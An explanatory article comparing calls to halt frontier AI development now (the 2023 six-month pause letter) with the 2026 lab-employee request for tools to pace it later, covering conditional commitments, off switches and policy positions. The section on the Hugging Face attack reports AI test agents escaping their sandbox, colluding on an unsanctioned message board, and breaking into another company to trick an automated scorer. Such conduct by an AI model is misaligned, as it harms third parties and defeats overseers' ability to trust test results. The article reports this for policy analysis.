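# Halting AI development now or building the capacity to halt it later

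## From the 2023 call for a pause to the 2026 call for the means to slow down

The debate over halting artificial intelligence is about whether, when and how to stop or slow the work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. Participants often agree about the danger but disagree about what to do first. Some want companies and governments to stop or slow this work now. Others want them to first build the technical, legal and institutional means to do so, and to decide later whether to use them. An open letter took the first position in March 2023, when it called for a six-month pause. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies took the second in July 2026, when they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down and left open whether anyone should use them.

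### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that produces them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of their systems now operate as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, so a government that wanted to limit frontier AI could count the physical hardware.

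Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, so that each generation might produce the next one faster than people could. AI already does some of this work. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only one part of research, and people at Anthropic still decide what to build, but the worry is what happens as their role shrinks.

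Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The usual explanation starts with misalignment, a gap between what developers intended and how a system behaves. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this gap may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or ability. Nobody has a good estimate of the odds. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question named loss of control. A disaster caused by loss of control cannot be likelier than an AI disaster of any kind, so these numbers are better evidence that researchers took the danger seriously than of how large it is.

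### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

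This request was narrower than "stop AI", since labs could keep selling existing products and doing most kinds of research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation. According to the FAQs, most researchers regarded total computation as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model.

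Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. In parallel, policymakers would set up new regulators, rules on liability, and a system for tracking highly capable models and large pools of compute. The 2023 signatories therefore already wanted the means of later control, but they wanted the pause first and hoped it would help produce those means. The institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter contains no explicit rule for ending the pause if the protocols were late.

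The institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and answered, "We agree. That point is now."

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed at launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Prominent academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave the letter scientific credibility, but few signatories worked at the companies that would have had to stop training, and those companies continued. The institute's selection of leading signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

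### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 statement came out one week after OpenAI disclosed the incident that did most to shape that summer's debate. OpenAI had been testing models on a set of very hard hacking problems when its agents broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The core of the attack ran from 8 to 13 July, and OpenAI learned of it only about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to the agents' records, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned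 message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents could already fake answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Early reports had said the agents were stealing the answers to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of its frontier development. Either way, a leading lab had stopped some of its work without any treaty or order, though only after its agents had attacked another company.

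### The 2026 statement, clause by clause

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went online on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The idea predated the Hugging Face disclosure, since Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The text is three short paragraphs long, and much of its meaning depends on small words.

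The 2026 text opens with the benefits of AI. The signatories write that it could help to create a "dramatically better future", but that nothing guarantees this. They do not name the bad outcome, whereas the 2023 letter asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The signatories, who are well placed to know, report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They add that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and they themselves assert "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun human ability to understand or control the systems. Their concern is therefore specifically recursive self-improvement, whereas the 2023 call listed a broader set of harms that included propaganda and lost jobs.

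The second paragraph contains the claim on which the rest depends, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The words "may" and "option" are hedges. Signatories accept that a slowdown could become necessary and that people should be able to choose it, but they need not think it necessary today, or even probable.

Most of the signatories could raise the matter with their own management, but they are writing to a government because, they say, every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They also claim that the world today lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. If they are right, a halt in 2026 would have to rely on improvised methods or on trust. It would not follow that a halt is impossible, and the signatories do not say that it is.

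In the third paragraph, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They tie this request to the government's "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". To pace, here, means to slow the growth of capability on purpose without necessarily stopping it. The request covers only automated AI development at the frontier. It doesn't set a date or a limit on training, describe the tools, or specify what evidence or event would trigger their use, and the signatories make no commitments about their own conduct.

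### Who signed

The site listed 1,134 signatories on the first day. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), saved that list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous; 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatories in early August, and by 19 September the total was 1,386. The organisers had evidently collected most of the names before they published.

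The 2026 statement has more senior signatories than the 2023 call for a pause. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, appear near the top of the September version of the list. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. At least two people, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google, signed in both 2023 and 2026.

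The number of signatures looks more modest as a share of staff. On the evening of the launch, the researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the result in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
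| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These figures are rough. LinkedIn headcounts include sales staff and recruiters as well as researchers. Trask's figure for Google seems to divide signatures from the whole company by the staff of DeepMind alone, which would overstate DeepMind's share. An employee who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about a manager's reaction, or never opened the email.

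An earlier request to the same workforce is a better comparison. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six signatories among current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them corporate leaders. Nine months later, more than a thousand people from those companies signed a request for the means to slow down. Some of that difference must come from events in between, and some from the organisers' work inside the labs and the offer of anonymity, but it is hard to believe that asking for a means of slowing down rather than a ban made no difference.

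### How the press reported it

Several newsrooms missed the distinction between asking for a slowdown and asking for the means to slow down. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, opens with staff urging the government to slow AI development and mentions the request for tools only in the next sentence. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, ran *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). The OECD's AI incident monitor used the machine-written heading *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), above a summary that gets the request roughly right. Engadget instead framed the request as one for regulation, in Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026).

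Other outlets described the petition carefully. A Reuters story, published by The Standard as *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, kept to the petition's text. According to a list of headlines in The AI Daily Brief, NBC News reported that top scientists were asking for "tools to pace AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said explicitly that the petition was "not a call to stop", and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarized it as "Build the brake".

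The confusion is understandable, because some signatories do want a slowdown and said so beside their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". But Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A signature on this statement shows that someone wants the means to slow down to exist. A reader who saw a headline saying that Amodei and Pachocki had called for a slowdown would have misunderstood their position.

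### The question

The requests of 2023 and 2026 have more in common than their reputations suggest, and differ mainly in order. The 2023 signatories wanted to halt development and build institutions during the halt, while the 2026 signatories want to build the means to slow development while it continues, and use them if they must. Both groups can claim to be protecting people's freedom to decide. A halt now might preserve choices that further progress would remove, but a badly designed one might collapse and discredit the next attempt. Preparation might make a later halt far easier to carry out, but it might also finish too late or produce a power that nobody dares to use. It is unclear which course would leave people with more and better choices later.

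## Halting, promising to halt and being able to halt

Stopping AI development, promising to stop it and being able to stop it are different things, and proposals that sound alike often call for different ones.

Present restraint is halting or slowing development now, so that a developer leaves undone some work it would otherwise have done. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, while the company strengthened its safeguards.

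A conditional commitment is a promise to halt later if a stated condition is met. The trigger is the evidence or event that is supposed to set off the halt. Until the trigger occurs, the promise need not slow AI development.

A capacity to halt is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development on demand and check that it has stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, calls a worldwide version of this capacity an off switch. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe it as the infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop all dangerous AI work, possibly for decades. They want an eventual halt but mainly ask for the means to carry one out, and they write that building these "does not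 entail shutting down immediately". The name can obscure this distinction. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development, and admitted that "branding is hard", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### How they come apart

A company can promise to stop without outsiders being able to check that it does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development in certain situations, but it judges for itself whether those situations exist. Outsiders review its compliance about once a year, but they check whether it followed its procedures, not whether it judged the risks correctly. Outside experts examine its risk reports only in some cases. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, wrote of an earlier 2026 version that Anthropic would "effectively be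 grading its own homework". Anthropic's board can also change the policy, after consulting a trust that oversees the company.

A state can have the power to stop something without having promised to use it. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that the government did this with few rules and little transparency, so no company could have known in advance which capability would lead to a suspension. This power was also narrower than a capacity to halt AI development, because the government held back only finished models and the companies could go on training new ones.

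A government can declare a halt that it cannot enforce. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under which laws. Even with clear legal authority, officials would find a large data centre more easily than a few researchers improving an algorithm. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that any chips outside the halt would be able to do more as algorithms improved. An unenforceable halt might still be worth declaring, because some developers would comply and other countries would see that the government took the danger seriously. But it would depend on developers' good faith, and those who ignored the halt would gain the most.

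### Different kinds of halt

Pacing, or slowing down on purpose without stopping, can be hard to tell from a halt. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and better algorithms triple what they get from each unit of it, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

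If the full pace is a ninefold increase a year, half the pace is a √9 = threefold increase, and a complete halt is no increase. So if governments froze training compute while researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, progress would continue at half the pace. Freezing one ingredient of progress is usually pacing, even if supporters call it a halt. The numbers are illustrative, and a freeze that also limited experiments would slow algorithmic improvement too.

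On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). If the labs did so and kept to it, they would be restraining AI development now without halting it.

The number of developers taking part also matters. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes two things a developer can do without anyone else's agreement. It can "burn a lead", which means slowing down only as much as it can without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race. But a three-month lead gives it at most three months, and if it drops out, the other developers carry on. Collective restraint, through a law or a treaty, can last longer and cover more developers, but someone has to organise it and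 check that developers comply.

Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to show that collective restraint may be less hopeless than people assume. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning the race may not be worth that. Each country then prefers to do what the other does, so good evidence that the other is going slowly might be enough to keep both slow. The probabilities are invented, and the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, as Carlsmith acknowledges. But it shows why verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, matters much more to a coordinated halt than to a unilateral one.

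The word "conditional" is also confusing, because a halt can have a condition for starting, a condition for ending, or both. The 2023 call for an immediate pause had neither. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence has only a condition for ending. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, its signatories want a prohibition to start now and last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". They don't say who would decide when those requirements are met.

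A fixed-term pause ends on schedule whether or not AI has become safer, while a halt that lasts until a condition is met might never end. Carlsmith is wary of demands for something like a formal proof of safety, because delay also does harm, including by allowing other catastrophes that safe AI might have helped to prevent. Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints, where developers must meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of capability, and thinks the law should require a neutral party to certify that they have met it.

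### The 2023 argument for waiting for a trigger

Six months after the open letter, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, argued over pausing AI development in the *AI Pause Debate* (2023), a series of essays. An anonymous employee of a major AI lab argued for a pause that would start only if a model showed dangerous abilities in standard tests required by regulators. If, for example, a model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop improving it until the company could show that the danger would not arise. The employee preferred this to a temporary, unconditional ban on models more powerful than GPT-4.

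The main argument was that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable and therefore more useful models to study, and that it might last longer because more people would have seen evidence of danger. The author also expected a conditional pause to win wider support. Most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system even if they disagree about whether one is near, and no company would have to give up something it was already doing.

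The essay also listed advantages of an unconditional pause: it is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. The author proposed setting a low threshold to make a conditional pause less likely to come too late. The author thought the leading companies cared at least somewhat about safety, and so did not expect them to game a conditional pause in the short term.

Others shared this view. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, connected the essay to the "surgical pause", in which a leading lab saves its lead and uses it for safety work when that would help most. *Coordinated Pausing* contains a similar plan, in which a group of developers would pause in response to dangerous test results. It also cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is strong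 agreement, but the statement is hard to object to because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open.

Later experience has weakened the author's answer about gaming. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could bring expensive safeguards or a pause, which, as Williams and Freund point out, gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Thresholds have also been hard to write. In July 2026 Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated AI research, saying it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test, which is a bad sign for plans to use test scores to trigger a halt. The prediction about support has held up better, since many more lab employees signed the 2026 request for the means to slow down than signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

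A commenter on the essay raised a different problem, which is that countries take years to negotiate treaties and would have to begin long before a model crossed the threshold. This seems right, and it means that a conditional pause does not avoid the work of building a capacity to halt. If no one has the means ready when a model crosses the threshold, no pause will follow.

### If-then commitments

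AI companies adopted a softer version of the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this version, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. A developer whose model has this ability must release the model only in ways that reliably prevent such use, and store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do these things, it should not deploy or even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

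Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because the ideal experiment would have novices produce and release a weapon. Developers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. A careful developer therefore has to act before it is sure that a model has crossed the tripwire.

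An if-then commitment requires a halt only when the safeguards aren't ready, so a developer with good enough safeguards could cross every tripwire without halting. This makes such commitments attractive to people who disagree about the danger, since someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the promise to require little more than some tests. Whether a developer halts therefore depends on how strictly someone judges the safeguards.

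OpenAI's rule became less explicit about halting. According to Karnofsky, the original framework allowed further development only of models rated "high" or below after safeguards, so a "critical" rating would have stopped the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development once a model reaches the critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI determined in August 2026 that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. There may be good reasons to rewrite rules that mostly date from 2023, but a safety promise is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it when a model approaches the threshold.

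In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, arguably the most dangerous case. There, Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy already had an escape clause for this case, and think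 it better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not honour.

Governments could make if-then commitments to each other. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* takes up a recommendation by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists for commitments that take effect when AI systems cross agreed red lines. One technical breakthrough might leave only months between the warning and the danger, so governments would have to agree on the treaty beforehand.

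### Four questions for any proposal

The labels that people give their proposals are often misleading. These questions work better:

1. Does it slow anything today?
2. Does it bind a later decision?
3. Does it make a later halt more feasible?
4. Who decides?

Present restraint slows AI development now, a conditional commitment binds someone to halt if a condition is met, and work on a capacity to halt makes a later halt more feasible. A treaty that a state must publicly leave binds more than a policy that a company's own board can amend. These approaches can also differ in who can start, extend and end a halt. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 slowed some development but bound nobody, and OpenAI alone decided on it. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't slow development or bind anyone, but it would make a later halt more feasible if governments acted on it. Its signatories leave open who would decide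 on that halt.

Many proposals do several of these things at once.

| Proposal | Slows anything today? | Binds a later decision? | Makes a later halt more feasible? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | No | No | Yes | The government that holds the registry |
| Treaty that freezes training and sets up inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | The member states |
| Moratorium that lapses unless renewed | Yes | Barely | Not by itself | The legislature, at each renewal |
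| Licensing law with a high threshold | Not yet | Yes | Yes | The regulator |

If a law required owners of AI chips to report where they keep them, the registry would make a halt easier, and critics could call it a first step towards one. A later government would still have to decide to halt, though, and it might know where every chip was but have no legal power to switch any of them off. The registry would also have to cover smaller and smaller owners as algorithms improve, because developers could do dangerous work with fewer chips.

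A treaty with a freeze and inspectors doesn't fit the choice between halting now and preparing to halt later, because the member states would do both. If the freeze starts on signature, each state has to trust the others until the inspectors are ready. If it starts only once the inspectors are ready, the treaty is a conditional commitment, and a state can delay the freeze by obstructing the inspectors. The inspectors might also stay on after the freeze ends, which would leave the states some capacity to halt again once development had resumed.

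A one-year moratorium initially has the same effect as one that lasts until repeal, but it lapses if legislators cannot agree to renew it. A renewal date forces people to look at the evidence again, though it puts the burden on those who want to extend the moratorium. It also lets developers plan when to have their next training run ready.

**Licensing law with a high threshold.** Suppose a law bans training above some threshold without a licence, and no existing model comes near it. The law changes nothing at first, but it will start to restrain developers when models reach the threshold, without another vote. The legislators have therefore made a conditional commitment on behalf of their successors. They have also created a regulator with staff and legal powers, which is part of a capacity to halt. The law's effect will depend on that regulator, which could approve every application or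 none. A compute threshold is easy to check, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the compute and no licence. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but the regulator has to rely on tests to apply it.

### Preserving an option and creating one

Barnett and Scher ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt". But if the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are right about the missing tools, the world doesn't yet fully have that option, and somebody has to create it. In the meantime, people can preserve the conditions that would make a halt possible.

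Some of these conditions are unusually favourable today. Developers need many thousands of chips to train frontier models, and that many chips are hard to hide and come from a concentrated supply chain. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not last, because better algorithms could reduce the number of chips that dangerous work requires, and more countries could learn to make their own. A company could also publish the weights of a very capable model (the numbers needed to run it) and could never take them back. Barnett and Scher ask how far such models could spread before an off switch became infeasible. As one test of whether a model is too dangerous to spread, they suggest asking whether the world could still build an off switch afterwards.

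The people building the tools to halt AI development don't know how long they have. Suppose they need three years, and controlling chips remains an effective way to control AI for five. The tools would then be useful for two years. If the work started two years late, it would finish just as chip controls stopped being effective. These numbers are made up, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

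Several groups want governments to start preparing now without slowing AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments risk making bad rules if they regulate too early and may miss their chance if they regulate too late, so they should build their ability to govern AI now. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. These are sensible ways to create an option to halt, but they do little to preserve the conditions that option depends on. Someone who wants to be able to halt AI development in five years may need to support some restraint today, for instance on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

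## How researchers, companies, campaigners and governments frame the choice

### Preparing without slowing down

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock want governments to prepare for a time when they may have to restrain AI, and to avoid restraining it in the meantime. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and their essay *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) makes the most detailed case for putting capacity first. They start from four assumptions:

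1. Developers may well build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

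Someone who expects AI to turn out well can accept all four.

Winter and Bullock use "radical" to describe how much effort governments should put into keeping their options open. They think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They are much less willing to burden developers, and think the rules should barely slow them down and taxpayers should pay for nearly all of the measures.

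Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments better information or better staff. AI companies would publish their safety policies, report more sensitive matters to the government in private, and submit to independent audits. Whistleblowers could report a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. In the US, Congress would give the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a firm legal basis and more money. Congress would also leave state AI laws alone until it had federal rules to replace them. The government would write voluntary security standards to help labs protect their model weights from foreign spies. Winter and Bullock think such rules can be very light. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and officials later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email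 each every few months.

They also want rules that regulators can update quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, regulators could not have lowered the threshold without the legislature passing another bill.

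A government that adopted everything on Winter and Bullock's list would understand frontier AI much better but might still be unable to stop a training run. Wider emergency powers could change that, but Winter and Bullock left them out because officials could also use them to punish political enemies or stay in office.

They reject both an international treaty against frontier development and a moratorium on building data centres, writing that "we think those policy suggestions are bad". They argue that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also see no realistic chance of either proposal becoming law soon. Even so, they ask people who want a moratorium to support their measures while campaigning for more. In a shorter version of the case, Bullock (2026) makes a similar appeal to libertarians,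 who may suspect that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock replies that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad of a government that can do it competently. "Optionality" therefore suits people who disagree about whether to slow AI down but want to act before they settle that question.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, also wants to build the means to restrain AI development first, but is more sympathetic to using them. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and argues that making AI safe takes time and that in some realistic scenarios people will run out of time unless they slow down. Opponents who admit that such scenarios are realistic are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if one comes about, Carlsmith writes.

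Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would considerably restrain AI development as it approached transformative systems. Whether to do so in the actual world is harder to judge, because an international halt could concentrate power or let authoritarian states catch up. People might later find that every available form of restraint would do more harm than good, even if AI still posed a serious risk. Carlsmith also disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to largely abandon technical work and push for restraint instead. For someone with these doubts, building the capacity to halt is attractive because having it doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

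### Preparing in order to halt

The *Summary* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 research agenda compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | What happens | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries together build the ability to stop AI development, and probably use it | None that MIRI considers decisive |
| US national project | The US races to build superintelligence first and to control AI development worldwide | Very high risk of losing control of the AI, and a significant risk of war |
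| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to the companies | Does nothing to prevent loss of control, and open release of powerful models would help terrorists |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Could start a war, and governments might not spot a project in time |

MIRI thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, so it regards only the first scenario as acceptable. It calls a global halt the only sufficient response. But if a halt "is not politically feasible at this time", MIRI wants countries to start by building the off switch, so that they can halt once the political will exists.

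It presents this first step as something almost anyone could support, saying it "seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology". Governments could use the same monitoring against terrorists seeking AI's help with a weapon, so a country might join without accepting that AI threatens everyone's survival.

MIRI also describes how countries might come to use the switch. An AI disaster might serve as a "warning shot" and persuade governments to agree on a short pause, which would give them time to arrange a long moratorium. Countries might also act before any warning shot, since a catastrophe could come without one. Many uses of AI would continue during the moratorium, including narrow systems for biology and medicine.

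Winter and Bullock could support some of the same preparations as MIRI, but they hope that governments will never need to do anything dramatic, whereas MIRI sees the off switch as the first stage of a halt that it already thinks necessary. The phrase "off switch" suggests that someone intends to switch AI off, so it is harder to win support for an "off switch" than for "optionality", even among people who would accept the preparations themselves.

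### Halting first

MIRI is working on halting AI development now as well as on building the capacity to halt it later. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which countries would not build superintelligence until they could do it safely. Carlsmith describes it as aimed purely at halting further progress, in a scenario where the US and China both join willingly and press other countries to follow. The drafters concede that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

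PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. The pause would end when developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI's aim is close to MIRI's, but PauseAI asks the public to demand the pause.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wants the US to halt before there is a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious. The US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and Lifland suggests MIRI's proposed treaty as one model. He recommends resuming development only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless.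 In that case, the US should proceed as slowly as it can without losing, while finding other ways to slow China down.

Lifland thinks China's cooperation is necessary because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. The pause is therefore partly an opening move in a negotiation, and it can be called off. Lifland expects a halt to help create trust, whereas most people who want to build capacity first expect verification and trust to make a halt possible.

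The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving would not wait for even one government to act. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints Irving's view that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. Irving argued that if one person or lab stopped, others would find it easier to stop too. He added that his view depends on how dangerous the situation is, and that industry agreements, federal laws and treaties would all be better than a lab stopping alone. But those might take years, and he wasn't sure the world had that long.

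In an August 2026 letter, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He quoted the companies' own promises, including Meta's 2025 promise to "stop development" of an AI that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the danger. He also cited the July statement by lab employees as a call for "a pause button", though its organisers had deliberately avoided the word "pause". The letter ended by threatening that Sanders and other senators would act if the companies did not.

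### The argument over the word "pace"

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the July statement clause by clause and called it progress, but "softpedaling". The signatories had opened by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement with how much it could improve commutes.

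Soares also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make readers think of models that break out of a test and hack a company, when many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. Soares argued that the statement should have said the world may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz, who reprinted this criticism, also preferred that sentence but defended the one that people signed. Many signatories would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop". The phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", which Mowshowitz thought was right because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could then ask for the same thing. Soares was judging whether the signatories had told the public what they believe, while Mowshowitz was judging how much a statement could contain before senior people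 at rival companies refused to sign it.

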